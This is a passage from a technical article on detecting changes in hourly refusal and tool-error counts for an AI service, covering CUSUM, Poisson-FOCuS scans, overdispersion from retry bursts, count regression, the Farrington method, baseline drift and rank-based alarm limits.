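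Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this optimum as the required average run length goes to infinity. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for the problem. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any average run length of at least one observation, which includes a target of 720 hours. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson extended his result to continuous time, including a change in the rate of a Poisson process. In continuous time, the total jumps by 0.262 with each refusal and falls steadily by 30 an hour between refusals, and the alarm can go off in the middle of an hour.

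The theorem has strict conditions:

- Observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it.
- The operator knows both distributions exactly.
- The change lasts.
- The cost of delay grows in proportion to its length.

Real services violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Traffic varies over the day, so hourly counts don't share one distribution. This is probably the least serious problem, because Wang and Xie note that the approximate results still hold for data that are not identically distributed, provided the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant.

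Dependence between events is a much worse problem. In the earlier example, retries made refusals arrive in bursts of five. With the threshold of 25.1, a single hour with 28 bursts triggers an alarm, which happens about once in 19 hours. The average run length therefore falls from 4,300 hours to less than 19. CUSUM's optimality assumes a correct likelihood, but the likelihood used here treats the refusals within a burst as independent.

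The worst-case criterion may also not be what the operator wants. Xie and colleagues call it pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful history before the change. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that it may not suit short-lived changes, where an alarm after the change has ended is of little use. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson point out that if the damage from an undetected change grows exponentially, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best detector. A slightly raised refusal rate probably does about the same harm each hour, but the hourly harm from an attack that spreads may grow over time.

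### Scanning every start time and size

The most awkward condition in practice is that the operator has to specify the size of the change in advance. To avoid this, the operator can run several CUSUMs, each designed for a different size, or use a generalised likelihood ratio test, which tests every start time and every size at once. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) gives a fast way to run this test on Poisson counts.

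For any start time, let a be the number of events since then and b the number expected at the baseline rate. If the rate has been multiplied by μ, the log-likelihood ratio is

a × log(μ) − b × (μ − 1).

This is the CUSUM sum without fixing the size of the increase in advance. It is largest when μ equals the observed increase, a/b, where its value is a × log(a/b) − (a − b). The scan calculates this maximum for every start time and raises an alarm if the largest result passes a threshold. Ward and colleagues express thresholds in standard deviations, where k standard deviations correspond to a value of k²/2, so a 5-sigma threshold is 12.5.

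In the six-hour example, the interval from hour 4 to hour 6 has a = 377 and b = 300. The estimated increase is 26%, and the scan's value is 9.1, or about 4.3 sigma. The scan also works when traffic varies, because b is the sum of the expected counts for the hours in the interval.

The number of start times to check grows each hour, reaching 8,760 after a year of hourly data, but the algorithm can permanently discard most of them. An older and a newer start time will gain the same observed and expected events from now on, so the difference between their curves never changes. If the newer interval also has no higher ratio of observed to expected events than the older one, it can never provide the stronger evidence for any size of increase, so the algorithm drops it.

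At the end of hour 5 in the example, the interval that starts in hour 4 has 248 refusals against 200 expected, a ratio of 1.24. The interval that starts in hour 5 has a lower ratio, 1.21, so the detector drops hour 5 as a possible start of a change. Hour 6 has a ratio of 1.29, higher than that of any older interval, so the detector keeps it as the possible start of a larger change. After six hours, only hours 2, 4 and 6 remain as possible starts.

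Ward and colleagues prove that the expected number of surviving start times after T steps is between log(T)/2 and (log(T) + 1)/2, which is about five for a year of hourly data. Pruning gives the same result as an exhaustive search. The saving in computation matters to an operator who tracks thousands of combinations of tool, model and customer, or who checks every second, though any computer could do the full search for one hourly series. Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *focus and focus-cpt*, provide the method as a package for R and Python, with Poisson and binomial versions and an option to estimate the pre-change rate from the same data.

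Because the scan tests more intervals, it will raise more false alarms than a single window or a single CUSUM at the same threshold. A sigma level also doesn't translate directly into an average run length, so the operator would need to simulate normal hours to find the threshold that gives a run length of 720.

The scan is also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If the operator sets the normal hourly count at 99 when it is really 100, the scan will treat the difference as a tiny, very long increase, and the evidence will typically reach 5 sigma after about 2,500 hours. Ward and colleagues let the user set the smallest increase worth finding, and the algorithm drops start times that support only smaller increases. With a 5-sigma threshold and a minimum increase of 5%, the scan on the invented service would look for changes up to about 100 hours long.

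### Tests on gamma-ray bursts

Ward and colleagues designed Poisson-FOCuS for small satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy light from distant exploding stars. A satellite counts photons against a slowly changing background, and a burst raises the count by an unknown amount for between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. Apart from the timescale, an operator monitoring event rates in an AI system faces a very similar problem.

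Older satellites check a fixed set of window lengths, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the shortest. In simulations by Ward and colleagues, Poisson-FOCuS found stronger evidence of a burst than such a set did when the brightest part of the burst fell between the available windows, but not when it fitted one window exactly.

Dilillo, Ward and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023). They simulated 30,000 series of photon counts with a short burst and 30,000 with a long, slowly rising one, at 30 levels of brightness. The background was constant at 350 photons a second. They first ran each detector on the background alone and recorded any alarm as false. If the detector raised no alarm, they added the burst and ran it again. Every detector used a 5-sigma threshold.

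Two detectors, an exhaustive search and Poisson-FOCuS, were given the true background rate. The other three estimated it from the data. One was Poisson-FOCuS with exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent counts more weight, and the other two used fixed-window methods modeled on those of the Fermi and Compton satellites.

| Detector | Background | Short bursts detected | Long bursts detected | False alarms, short set | False alarms, long set |
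|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Known | 63.4% | 83.3% | 26 | 351 |
| Poisson-FOCuS | Known | 62.9% | 83.6% | 16 | 230 |
| Poisson-FOCuS | Estimated | 63.0% | 72.1% | 23 | 368 |
| Fermi-style windows | Estimated | 54.7% | 62.2% | 9 | 89 |
| Compton-style windows | Estimated | 47.0% | 44.5% | 4 | 18 |

Poisson-FOCuS matched the exhaustive search when the background was known, as the theory predicts. Estimating the background made no significant difference for short bursts but reduced detection of long ones. The loss looks smaller in the overall figures because they include many bursts bright enough for any method to detect. At the brightness where Poisson-FOCuS detected half of the long bursts with a known background, it detected only 8.7% with an estimated one. Dilillo and colleagues explain that photons from a long, faint burst get counted in the background estimate, so the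 detector treats part of the burst as background. A baseline taken from the previous seven days misses slow drift for the same reason.

The comparison with the fixed windows is harder to interpret because the detectors shared a threshold but had different false alarm rates. Poisson-FOCuS with an estimated background found more bursts than the Fermi-style method, but on the long set it also raised about four times as many false alarms, so some of its advantage comes from being easier to set off. The simulated photons also followed the Poisson distribution exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the scan would handle refusals that arrive in clusters.

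Dilillo and colleagues then ran the version with an estimated background on three weeks of real data from the Fermi satellite. It found all 19 gamma-ray bursts that the satellite's own system had detected. In the third week, when the sun was very active, it also raised 16 alarms that matched nothing in the satellite's catalogues. Several detectors had registered each event, so these were probably real increases in radiation, but Dilillo and colleagues think most of them came from the sun rather than from gamma-ray bursts.

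## Clustered events and moving baselines

The simulated photons in the gamma-ray tests arrived independently, and their background rate stayed constant. By contrast, one user or agent can cause several refusals or tool errors in a row, and the normal rate of these events shifts with the time of day, the users and the software. Clustering and a shifting baseline both make hourly counts vary more than they would under the Poisson model, but they have different remedies.

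### Why events arrive in bursts

Automatic retries are the simplest cause of clustered errors. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent development kit retries a failed tool up to three times, so one fault can put four errors in the log.

Agents also retry on their own. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026; MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools) tested three software stacks and found that agents' next step was to call the same tool again after 18% to 24% of failures, depending on the stack. The agents treated every failure as possibly temporary. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* warns of "tool invocation storms" and suggests an alert at three times the baseline rate, but gives no data to support that figure.

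People behave similarly. When users in Kireyev's data wrote again after a refusal, they retried the refused request or escalated it, for instance with a jailbreak, in 78% of their non-empty messages. One prompt appears word for word in ten conversations with the same GPT-4-Turbo model, which refused it nine times.

That model's pool has 36,410 conversations, and 92.9% of them came from internet addresses that appear in the pool more than once. In the other pools with user data, the share ranges from 34% to 96%. These figures show that a few users can account for many of the events. They don't give a dispersion factor for hourly counts, because an address that returns after a month does not create a burst. The same work also estimated how refusals affect whether users keep talking, in a separate pool served by GPT-3.5-turbo, and allowing for repeat users made the standard error of that effect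 6.55 times larger. That ratio doesn't measure how much refusal counts vary, so it isn't a dispersion factor for them either.

### How bursts raise the variance

Suppose every refusal on the invented service comes in a burst of four. The average is still 100 refusals an hour, but they now come from an average of 25 independent bursts. The number of bursts has a standard deviation of 5, so the number of refusals has a standard deviation of 20 and a variance of 400. The dispersion factor, the variance divided by the mean, is 4. The count exceeds the three-sigma limit of 130 whenever there are 33 bursts or more, which happens in about 7% of hours, or about once every 14 hours on average. These are all false alarms. The 132 rule has the same false alarm rate, since 33 bursts make exactly 132 refusals.

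Real bursts vary in length. Let m be the average number of bursts an hour and B the size of a burst. If the bursts are independent, the number of bursts of any given size k is itself a Poisson count, with mean m × P(B = k). Each of those bursts adds k refusals, so together they contribute k × m × P(B = k) to the mean and k² × m × P(B = k) to the variance. Adding up over all sizes gives a mean of m × E[B] and a variance of m × E[B²], where E stands for the average. Therefore

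dispersion factor = E[B²] / E[B].

The dispersion factor is the average size of the burst that a randomly chosen refusal belongs to. Because the sizes are squared, a few long bursts matter more than many short ones. Suppose 83 of the 100 refusals come from separate users, and the other 17 from a script that runs a little less than once an hour and gets 20 refusals each time. The dispersion factor is then 4.2, slightly higher than if every user retried three times.

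For retries, if each failure has the same chance r of leading to another failure, the dispersion factor simplifies to (1 + r) / (1 − r). The agents that retried after 18% to 24% of failures would produce a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 if every retry failed too. Even a factor of 1.5 reduces the average run length of the 132 rule from 790 hours to about 140.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by counting bursts instead of refusals, for example by counting each user at most once an hour. In the example with the script, a 30% rise in everything moves the refusal count by 1.5 standard deviations and the burst count by 2.7. There is no such gain when all bursts are the same size. Counting bursts also hides any fault that makes them longer, such as an update that leaves agents stuck in a loop, so the operator should also chart the average burst length.

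### A test for overdispersion

To check for overdispersion, the operator takes the event counts from n past hours with similar traffic and divides their sample variance by their mean. If the counts are independent and Poisson with a constant mean, (n − 1) times this ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the test rejects the Poisson model when the ratio exceeds about 1.53 for a day of hourly counts, or 1.19 for a week.

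Weiß (2023), in *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, shows what can happen when someone skips this check. The data are particle counts for 200 silicon wafers from a semiconductor factory. Weiß deliberately made the textbook assumption that the first 50 counts were Poisson, with their observed mean of 1.48, and set up several charts to monitor the other 150.

An EWMA chart, which plots an exponentially smoothed average of the counts, raised an alarm at wafer 31, although its average run length should have been about 371 wafers. A chart of the individual counts raised an alarm at wafer 13. The mean had risen only slightly, to 1.67. The main problem was that the Poisson model had never fitted the counts. The first 50 already had a dispersion factor of 2.6, and the test above would have rejected the model with a p-value of about 4 in a billion. The dispersion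 factor was 3.5 in the later counts.

Weiß also simulated how an EWMA chart performs when the mean stays the same and only the dispersion factor is wrong. At a factor of 5/3, the average run length fell from about 370 observations to about 90.

The particle data also show that the variance alone doesn't identify the cause. Of the later wafers, 48% had no particles, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean would give 19%. Weiß found that a zero-inflated Poisson model, which adds zeros to an ordinary Poisson count, fitted reasonably well, though it predicted too few very high counts. An operator might see the same pattern in errors from a tool that agents use only in some hours. The remedy is to measure exposure in calls, because an hour with no calls provides no evidence about the tool.

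Counts with a moving baseline also fail the test. If the refusal rate follows a smooth daily cycle between 0.7% and 1.3%, and the refusals are otherwise Poisson, the dispersion factor over a whole day is 5.5, which is higher than with bursts of four. An operator who widened the limits to match would lose sensitivity unnecessarily, because the cycle is predictable. It makes sense to model the predictable part first and then measure the dispersion of what remains.

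### Quasi-Poisson and negative binomial limits

The quasi-Poisson model keeps the Poisson mean and multiplies the variance by a constant dispersion factor φ. The three-sigma limit for an expected count μ becomes

μ + 3 × √(φ × μ).

With μ = 100 and φ = 4, the limit is 160. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (Menssen, Dammann and colleagues, 2024) describes statistician David Laney's version for charts with varying exposure. For each past hour, the operator calculates how many Poisson standard deviations the rate was from its average. If the Poisson model is right, these scores have a standard deviation of about 1. Laney's correction multiplies the width of the limits by their observed standard deviation, which is 2 for bursts of four.

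The limit of 160 is still slightly too low, because overdispersed counts have a long upper tail. With bursts of four, the average run length is about 490 hours. To get it above 720 hours, the operator has to set the alarm at 42 bursts, or 168 refusals. Menssen and colleagues compared eight ways of setting limits in simulations and found that classical chart limits and the mean plus or minus two standard deviations did not hold their intended error rates. The best method used simulated data to adjust the upper and lower limits separately.

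Requiring more refusals before an alarm reduces false alarms but makes detection much slower. When the refusal rate rises to 1.3% and refusals still come in bursts of four, the rule that requires 168 refusals takes about 16 hours on average to detect the rise, compared with 2.3 hours for the rule that requires 132 when refusals are independent.

Bursts delay detection less with CUSUM. Because each burst is one piece of evidence, the operator divides the hourly log-likelihood ratio by four, to (0.262x − 30) / 4, and keeps the same threshold. The approximate delay rises fourfold, from 1.6 to 6.4 hours. CUSUM now saves more than eight hours on this change, compared with less than an hour when refusals were independent, so the case for using it is much stronger.

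The negative binomial distribution makes a different assumption, that the expected count itself varies from hour to hour. If it follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family for positive numbers) and the refusals are Poisson given that hour's expected count, the total is negative binomial. Its variance is

μ × (1 + κ × μ),

where κ measures how much the expected count varies. As Menssen and colleagues point out, the two models do not conflict when exposure is constant. At 100 refusals an hour, κ = 0.03 gives a dispersion factor of 4, exactly as before. When traffic changes, the three-sigma limits separate:

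| Requests in the hour | Expected refusals | Quasi-Poisson limit, φ = 4 | Negative binomial limit, κ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 29 (2.9%) | 21 (2.1%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 160 (1.6%) | 160 (1.6%) |
| 20,000 | 200 | 285 (1.42%) | 312 (1.56%) |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,190 (1.19%) | 1,528 (1.53%) |

Under the quasi-Poisson model, the estimated rate keeps getting more precise as traffic grows, so if a service grew tenfold, a rise to 1.3% would be easy to detect in one hour. Under the negative binomial model, the limit never falls below about 1.52%, however large the service gets, so the same rise would usually go unnoticed in any single hour.

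The choice between the quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models depends on why the counts vary. If the extra variation comes from retry bursts, doubling the number of users doubles the number of bursts but not their length, so the dispersion factor stays the same. If a news story prompts many people to ask about a topic the model won't discuss, the chance of refusal rises across the whole service, and the dispersion factor grows with traffic. An operator can check by calculating the factor separately for quiet and busy hours. Similar values support the quasi-Poisson model, and a higher value in busy hours supports the negative binomial. Many services probably have both kinds of variation, and an operator whose traffic is growing should repeat the check, since a limit that worked last year may now be badly wrong.

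### Correlation from one hour to the next

A script that runs for six hours affects six hourly counts in a row. Counts can be autocorrelated, meaning correlated with earlier counts in the same series, even when the dispersion factor is exactly 1.

Weiß gives a model in which hourly refusal counts are correlated, though each is exactly Poisson with a mean of 100. Each refusal has a probability ρ of carrying over to the next hour, as if some users were still trying, and new refusals arrive independently to make up the rest. Counts h hours apart then have a correlation of ρ^h. The dispersion test compares the variance of the counts with their mean and ignores their order, so it isn't designed to detect this correlation.

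The 132 rule has the same chance of a false alarm in any one hour as before, though false alarms now tend to come in groups. Clustering degrades CUSUM more because CUSUM adds up successive hours. Over a long stretch, the variance of the total is (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) times the Poisson value, or three times as large when ρ is 0.5.

To check for autocorrelation, the operator can subtract the expected count from each hour's actual count and correlate each difference with the previous hour's. With a week of hourly data, a correlation beyond about 0.15 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. The expected counts have to account for the daily cycle, since otherwise two neighbouring afternoon hours will look related because both are busy.

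### Why the baseline moves

Some of the movement in baselines comes from traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (in UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. Over the year, total demand rose and then fell, the number of models in use each day rose from under 100 to a peak of more than 400, and prompts got longer. Most models, including many popular ones, got the majority of their requests from relatively few users.

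*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a platform with customers around the world. Requests did arrive in clusters, and the busiest 5% of seconds carried between about 9.5% and 18% of an hour's traffic, depending on model type and time of day. *ServeGen* (2025) also found that a Poisson process often describes request arrivals poorly. One model in its data had bursty traffic for two days, while another had no bursts for an entire day.

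These findings concern requests, and clustered requests don't necessarily mean clustered refusals. Suppose hourly traffic varies around 10,000 requests with a standard deviation of 2,000, and each request independently has a 1% chance of refusal. The raw refusal count has a dispersion factor of about 5. If the operator compares each count with 1% of that hour's requests, the factor falls to about 1. Overdispersion remains only if the requests in a cluster resemble each other, as they do when a script repeats one prompt.

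Adjusting for exposure doesn't correct for a change in who is using the service. An earlier example had 9,000 requests with a 0.5% chance of refusal and 1,000 with a 5.5% chance, for an expected total of 100 refusals. If the second group doubles to 2,000 requests and the first shrinks to 8,000, the expected total rises to 150. Total traffic and each group's refusal rate are unchanged, but the 132 rule raises an alarm in more than nine hours out of ten.

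Kireyev's data seem to contain a real case of a moving baseline. In the GPT-4-Turbo pool, the refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Every conversation in the pool went to the same dated version of the model, and Kireyev labelled them all afterwards with one procedure, so neither a model update nor a new labeller is a likely explanation. The prompts probably changed. Kireyev's statistical model predicted refusals from each prompt's content and risk score, and adding the date hardly improved it.

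The levels will not carry over to an ordinary service, because the pool contains only conversations whose first message a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, and the users had come to a free research chatbot. But the threefold rise shows that the baseline can shift even when an operator pins the model version.

### Count regression

Count regression gives each hour its own expected count. For the invented service, a simple version is

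log(expected refusals) = log(requests) + a + hour effect + weekday effect.

The term log(requests) is called an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the requests doubles the expected refusals. The constant a sets the overall rate. Because the formula adds logarithms, the effects multiply. Suppose the basic rate is 0.9%, Mondays have 1.1 times as many refusals per request as other days, and the hour starting at 9 a.m. has 1.2 times as many as other hours. On a Monday at 9 a.m. with 12,000 requests, the expected count is 12,000 × 0.009 × 1.1 × 1.2, or about 143. With φ = 4, the three-sigma limit is about 214.

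Modeling the hour of the day and the day of the week as separate effects takes 30 parameters. A separate baseline for every hour of the week would take 168, and four weeks of data would provide only four observations for each. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) describes an option with even fewer parameters, which represents the cycle with a few sine and cosine waves. This works well for smooth cycles but badly for sudden jumps, such as those from a batch job that starts at midnight. Holidays usually need their own terms.

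To account for a changing user mix, the operator can split the traffic into segments, such as free users, paying users and automated clients, and fit a separate rate for each. In the example above, the regression would predict 40 refusals from the first group and 110 from the second, so the total of 150 would raise no alarm. The segments must be based on who is asking, not on what the model does. If the operator defined a segment as "conversations with a refusal", the expected count would rise along with the actual count, and the monitor would miss the change.

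Small segments have little data of their own. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* presents a method developed to monitor sick leave. The method fits one negative binomial regression to all sites, with a random effect for each site that is assumed to come from a common normal distribution. A site with few cases therefore gets an estimate close to the average. The same approach would suit a service with hundreds of customers.

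The regression also gives a better estimate of the dispersion factor φ because it removes the predictable movement. For each hour, the operator squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The operator then estimates φ by summing these values over all hours and dividing by the number of hours minus the number of fitted effects.

### The Farrington method

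Disease surveillance has had these problems for decades. Case counts are often low and overdispersed, they vary with the seasons, and past outbreaks contaminate the historical data. In the 1990s the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues developed a method for British health authorities that many European institutes still use. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) attributes the method's success mainly to its working for many diseases without separate tuning. An operator with hundreds of event series also needs a method that works without tuning each one.

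The original method works on weekly counts:

1. Collect counts from the same time of year in earlier years. For week 45, these might be weeks 42 to 48 of each of the past five years.
2. Fit a quasi-Poisson regression with a constant and, if the data support it, a trend.
3. Find past counts that were far above the fitted values, give them less weight and fit the regression again, so that old outbreaks do not inflate the baseline.
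4. Predict the current week's count and calculate an upper limit.
5. Raise an alarm if the actual count is above the limit.

The limit in step 4 allows for two sources of error, the variation of the new count and the uncertainty of the baseline itself:

limit = μ + z × √(φ × μ + variance of the estimate of μ),

where z sets the false alarm rate. For the invented service with φ = 4 and z = 3, a baseline averaged from 28 comparable hours raises the limit from 160 to 161. With only four comparable hours it rises to 167.

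Allévius and Höhle apply the method to monthly cases of meningococcal disease in Germany. The upper limit for January 2008 is 21.1 if the prediction error is treated as normal, 24.5 after a transformation that reduces skew, and 24 with a negative binomial distribution. The actual count was 13, below all three limits, so none of them indicates an outbreak. A count of 23 would have exceeded only the first, so the assumed shape of the distribution can determine whether an alarm is raised when counts are small. The negative binomial here uses the quasi-Poisson variance φ × μ, so it changes the shape of the tail but doesn't include the growth in dispersion described earlier.

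A revised version from 2012 uses every week of the past few years except the most recent 26, so that an outbreak that has already begun can't raise its own baseline. It also adds a seasonal factor with ten levels. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* explains that the revision doesn't add more years because the way authorities collect and report data changes over time. AI operators have this problem on a shorter timescale, since models and labellers can change within months.

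Health authorities that monitor hundreds of diseases also need to know which alarms to look at first. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives the usual score:

exceedance = (actual count − expected count) / (limit − expected count).

A score of 1 or above triggers an alarm, and staff investigate the highest scores first. The usual false alarm probability is 0.005 for each disease each week. On hourly data, that probability would produce a false alarm every 200 hours on average, so the invented service would need about 0.0014, or roughly one false alarm a month.

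For hourly counts, an operator could use a weekly cycle instead of a yearly one, comparing Monday at 9 a.m. with the same hour, and perhaps neighbouring hours, on earlier Mondays. The UK Health Security Agency made a similar change during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily version for 316 local areas in England. The model included a trend and an effect for each day of the week, and used the number of people tested as its exposure. Its baseline covered 42 days and ended two weeks before the present.

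In March 2021, schools began testing pupils regularly, whether or not they had symptoms. The number of tests rose sharply, and the share that came back positive fell. About a week later, testing dropped again, the share rose, and more areas received the highest alert rating, probably because testing had changed. The agency then removed the offset for the number of tests and monitored case numbers alone, which changed the rating of one area shown in the paper from red to green.

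An AI service would have the same trouble if someone added an automated health check that sent 10,000 harmless requests an hour. The refusal rate would halve, then appear to double when the check stopped. Dropping exposure was a reasonable emergency measure in a pandemic, but it brings back all the problems of raw counts. For the AI service, it would be better to put the health check in its own segment. Simms and colleagues say that extra variables might have helped, but that they had no time to explore them.

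They also could not measure how many real outbreaks the system caught or missed, because nobody knew when they had occurred, so they measured forecast errors instead. The Farrington method has a long record in public health, but none of this work tests it on refusals or tool errors, where the cycles are shorter and a software release can change the baseline overnight.

### How a baseline absorbs a failure

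A baseline that keeps updating will eventually treat a lasting failure as normal. Salmon and colleagues show this with *Salmonella* cases in Germany in 2011. They used EARS, a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that sets its limit from the last seven counts. EARS detected an outbreak caused by contaminated sprouts, but the outbreak's counts raised the limit so much that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak immediately afterwards.

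Slow failures are worse because they may never trigger the first alarm. In an earlier example, the number of refusals per hour rose by one each day, and a seven-day average rose with it, so the excess over the average stayed at about 3.5. The pandemic system's baseline ignores the last 14 days and averages the 42 before that. With that baseline, the excess after 30 days would be about 27 refusals an hour, which CUSUM could detect quickly if the refusals were independent.

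The gap makes forecasts less accurate because they rely on older data. In Simms and colleagues' evaluation, areas averaged 216 cases a day, and the typical error was about 40 cases a day for forecasts one day ahead and 103 for forecasts 14 days ahead. Infections in a pandemic grow or shrink much faster than most refusal rates, so the gap should reduce accuracy less for an AI operator.

Adding a trend term removes much of the benefit, because a regression that can fit a steady rise also projects that rise forward. The excess after 30 days drops from 27 to about 15, and it disappears after 56 days, when the whole baseline lies within the drift. In public health, a trend can reflect better reporting, which authorities want to adjust for, but a trend in refusals may be the failure that the monitoring should detect. The same concern applies to the commercial tools that AWS recommends, whose limits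 adapt automatically to seasons and trends.

Operators can keep two baselines. One updates regularly and catches sudden changes. The other catches slow changes by staying fixed, except for calendar and segment effects, at a level that somebody has examined and approved. When the two differ by more than a set amount, say 10%, a person should find out why, because the statistics can show that the level has moved but not whether the users changed or the system got worse.

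### When to restart the baseline

A release can change the normal rate on purpose. If a new safety policy raises refusals from 100 to 130 an hour, the old baseline will produce alarms until somebody replaces it. The Farrington method can prolong the alarms, because it may treat the first hours at the new level as an outbreak and down-weight them.

Restarting the baseline automatically after every release is dangerous because any fault in the release becomes part of the new baseline. Before restarting, the operator needs evidence that the change is intended, for instance from a canary that ran the old and new versions side by side. Small changes can also accumulate over frequent releases. Thirty releases that each raise refusals by 1% would raise them by 35% in total, but each change would be too small to measure in a day, so only a comparison with the frozen baseline would reveal the increase.

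Good reasons to restart are dated changes known in advance, such as a new model version, a rewritten refusal policy, a different labeller or a new definition of exposure. An unexplained alarm is not a good reason. The operator may also have to react to releases elsewhere. The *FineServe* paper notes that a new model on a platform can quickly pull traffic away from the others, which changes the user mix of models that have not themselves changed. Segments should handle most of that shift without a restart.

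The operator can restart the baseline without discarding the whole history by adding a term to the regression that is zero before the release and one afterwards. This keeps the daily and weekly patterns, so only the level has to be estimated again. With φ = 4, one day of data gives the invented service's new level to within about 8%, and a week gives it to within 3%. After one day, the new baseline is good enough to detect a 30% rise but not a 5% one. If the release changed who uses the service at which hours, the old patterns may no longer apply, and the operator has to estimate those again too.

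Resetting CUSUM's total to zero when the baseline changes discards any evidence it has built up. Salmon and colleagues suggest a buffer period in which the CUSUM on the old baseline still raises the alarms while a second one runs silently on the new baseline. When the buffer ends, the second CUSUM takes over with the total it has reached, or with half the alarm threshold if that is higher. They propose this for routine yearly updates. After a release meant to change the refusal rate, the intended change will itself trigger alarms against the old baseline during the buffer, so the team should record how large a change it expects before the release and investigate any larger one.

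## Alarm limits taken from past data

The limits so far came from a count model, even when the operator estimated its dispersion from past hours. Many dashboards use a simpler rule that takes the mean and standard deviation of recent counts and raises an alarm when the current count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Because the standard deviation comes from the data, the limit rises when refusals arrive in bursts.

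### The rolling three-sigma rule

Setting the limit three standard deviations above the mean still assumes normally distributed counts, for which false alarms would come about every 741 hours. When refusals come in bursts of four, false alarms come about every 490 hours, even if the mean and standard deviation are exactly right.

The mean and standard deviation from a rolling window are only estimates. Even if the counts are normally distributed, a 24-hour window gives about one false alarm per 270 hours, and a one-week window about one per 630. A single extreme hour also inflates the standard deviation. After an hour with 300 refusals, the limit from a 24-hour window jumps from about 130 to about 234 and stays there for a day, so a rise to 200 refusals would not trigger an alarm during that time.

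If a dashboard includes the current hour in the window used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, that hour's value can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, where n is the number of hours in the window. For a ten-hour window the maximum is 2.85, so an alarm set at three standard deviations can never go off.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, object to such thresholds because the operator cannot tell how often they will flag normal observations. They recommend ranking each new observation among past ones.

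### Limits from ranks

Suppose the operator has counts from n past hours in which nothing was wrong. The conformal p-value of the current hour is

p = (number of past counts at least as high as the current one + 1) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 719 past hours had at least as many refusals as the current hour, the p-value is 5/720, or 0.7%. When the hourly counts are exchangeable, the chance that the p-value is at or below any level t is at most t.

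The proof starts by pooling the current count with the n past counts. Exchangeability means that the current count is equally likely to be any of these n + 1 values. For p to be k/(n + 1) or less, at most k of the values, including the current one, can be at least as high as the current one. No more than k values can meet this condition, because all the values that meet it are at least as high as the lowest of them. The chance that p is k/(n + 1) or less is therefore at most k/(n + 1). The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

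With counts from n past hours, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the current count is higher than every past one. A false alarm chance of 1 in 720 per hour therefore requires at least 719 past hours, or about 30 days. With exactly 719, the alarm goes off only when the current count is higher than all of them.

For the invented service, this rule gives almost the same limits as a correct count model. The highest of 719 Poisson counts with a mean of 100 is typically about 132. When events arrive in bursts of four, the highest count is typically about 168, the same figure we earlier had to calculate from the burst size.

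A particular month can still be unusually quiet. If the operator permanently sets the limit at one month's highest count, there is about a 14% chance that false alarms will come at more than twice the target rate. Using the tenth-highest count from ten months of data reduces that chance to below 1%, but the oldest data is then ten months old.

### Pooling hours with different baselines

Monday at 9 a.m. may normally have more refusals than Sunday at 3 a.m. Ranking each hour only among the same hours of earlier weeks accounts for this, but it gives only one past value a week. Collecting the 719 values needed for a p-value as small as 1/720 would take almost 14 years. With four weeks of history, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so an alarm every time an hour exceeds all four past values would be false about once every five hours.

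The operator therefore has to pool all hours, after removing the predictable differences between them. A count regression supplies an expected count for each hour, and the operator ranks the residuals,

(actual count − expected count) / √(expected count).

The residuals now have to be exchangeable, instead of the counts. This is more plausible but not guaranteed. Poisson counts exceed their mean by more than three standard deviations more often in quiet hours than in busy ones, so a pooled limit can have the right false alarm rate on average and still produce too many false alarms in quiet hours. Ranking counts by their tail probability under the model, instead of by their residuals, largely fixes this if the model's distribution has the right shape.

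The guarantee also requires the operator to fit the baseline on different hours from those used for ranking, as Hennhöfer and colleagues stress. A regression fits its own data slightly too well, so its residuals are smaller on those hours than on new ones. If the operator fits 30 parameters to the same 719 hours used for ranking, false alarms increase by nearly half.

When history is short, the operator can make fuller use of the data with cross-validation, which leaves out one week at a time, fits the baseline to the others and calculates residuals for the week left out. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that such methods have weaker guarantees than a clean split. Their software can also smooth the past scores into a continuous curve, which allows p-values below 1/(n + 1) but removes the validity guarantee.

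### Resampling blocks of hours

Correlation between neighbouring hours violates exchangeability too. It affects CUSUM more than a limit on single hours, and a ranking of single hours doesn't give CUSUM's threshold. The moving-block bootstrap estimates one from stretches of past data:

1. Remove the predictable cycle from the history, leaving residuals.
2. Draw blocks of, say, 24 consecutive hours at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial series.
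3. Run the detector on this series and record when it first raises an alarm.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and adjust the threshold until the average time to the first alarm is 720 hours.

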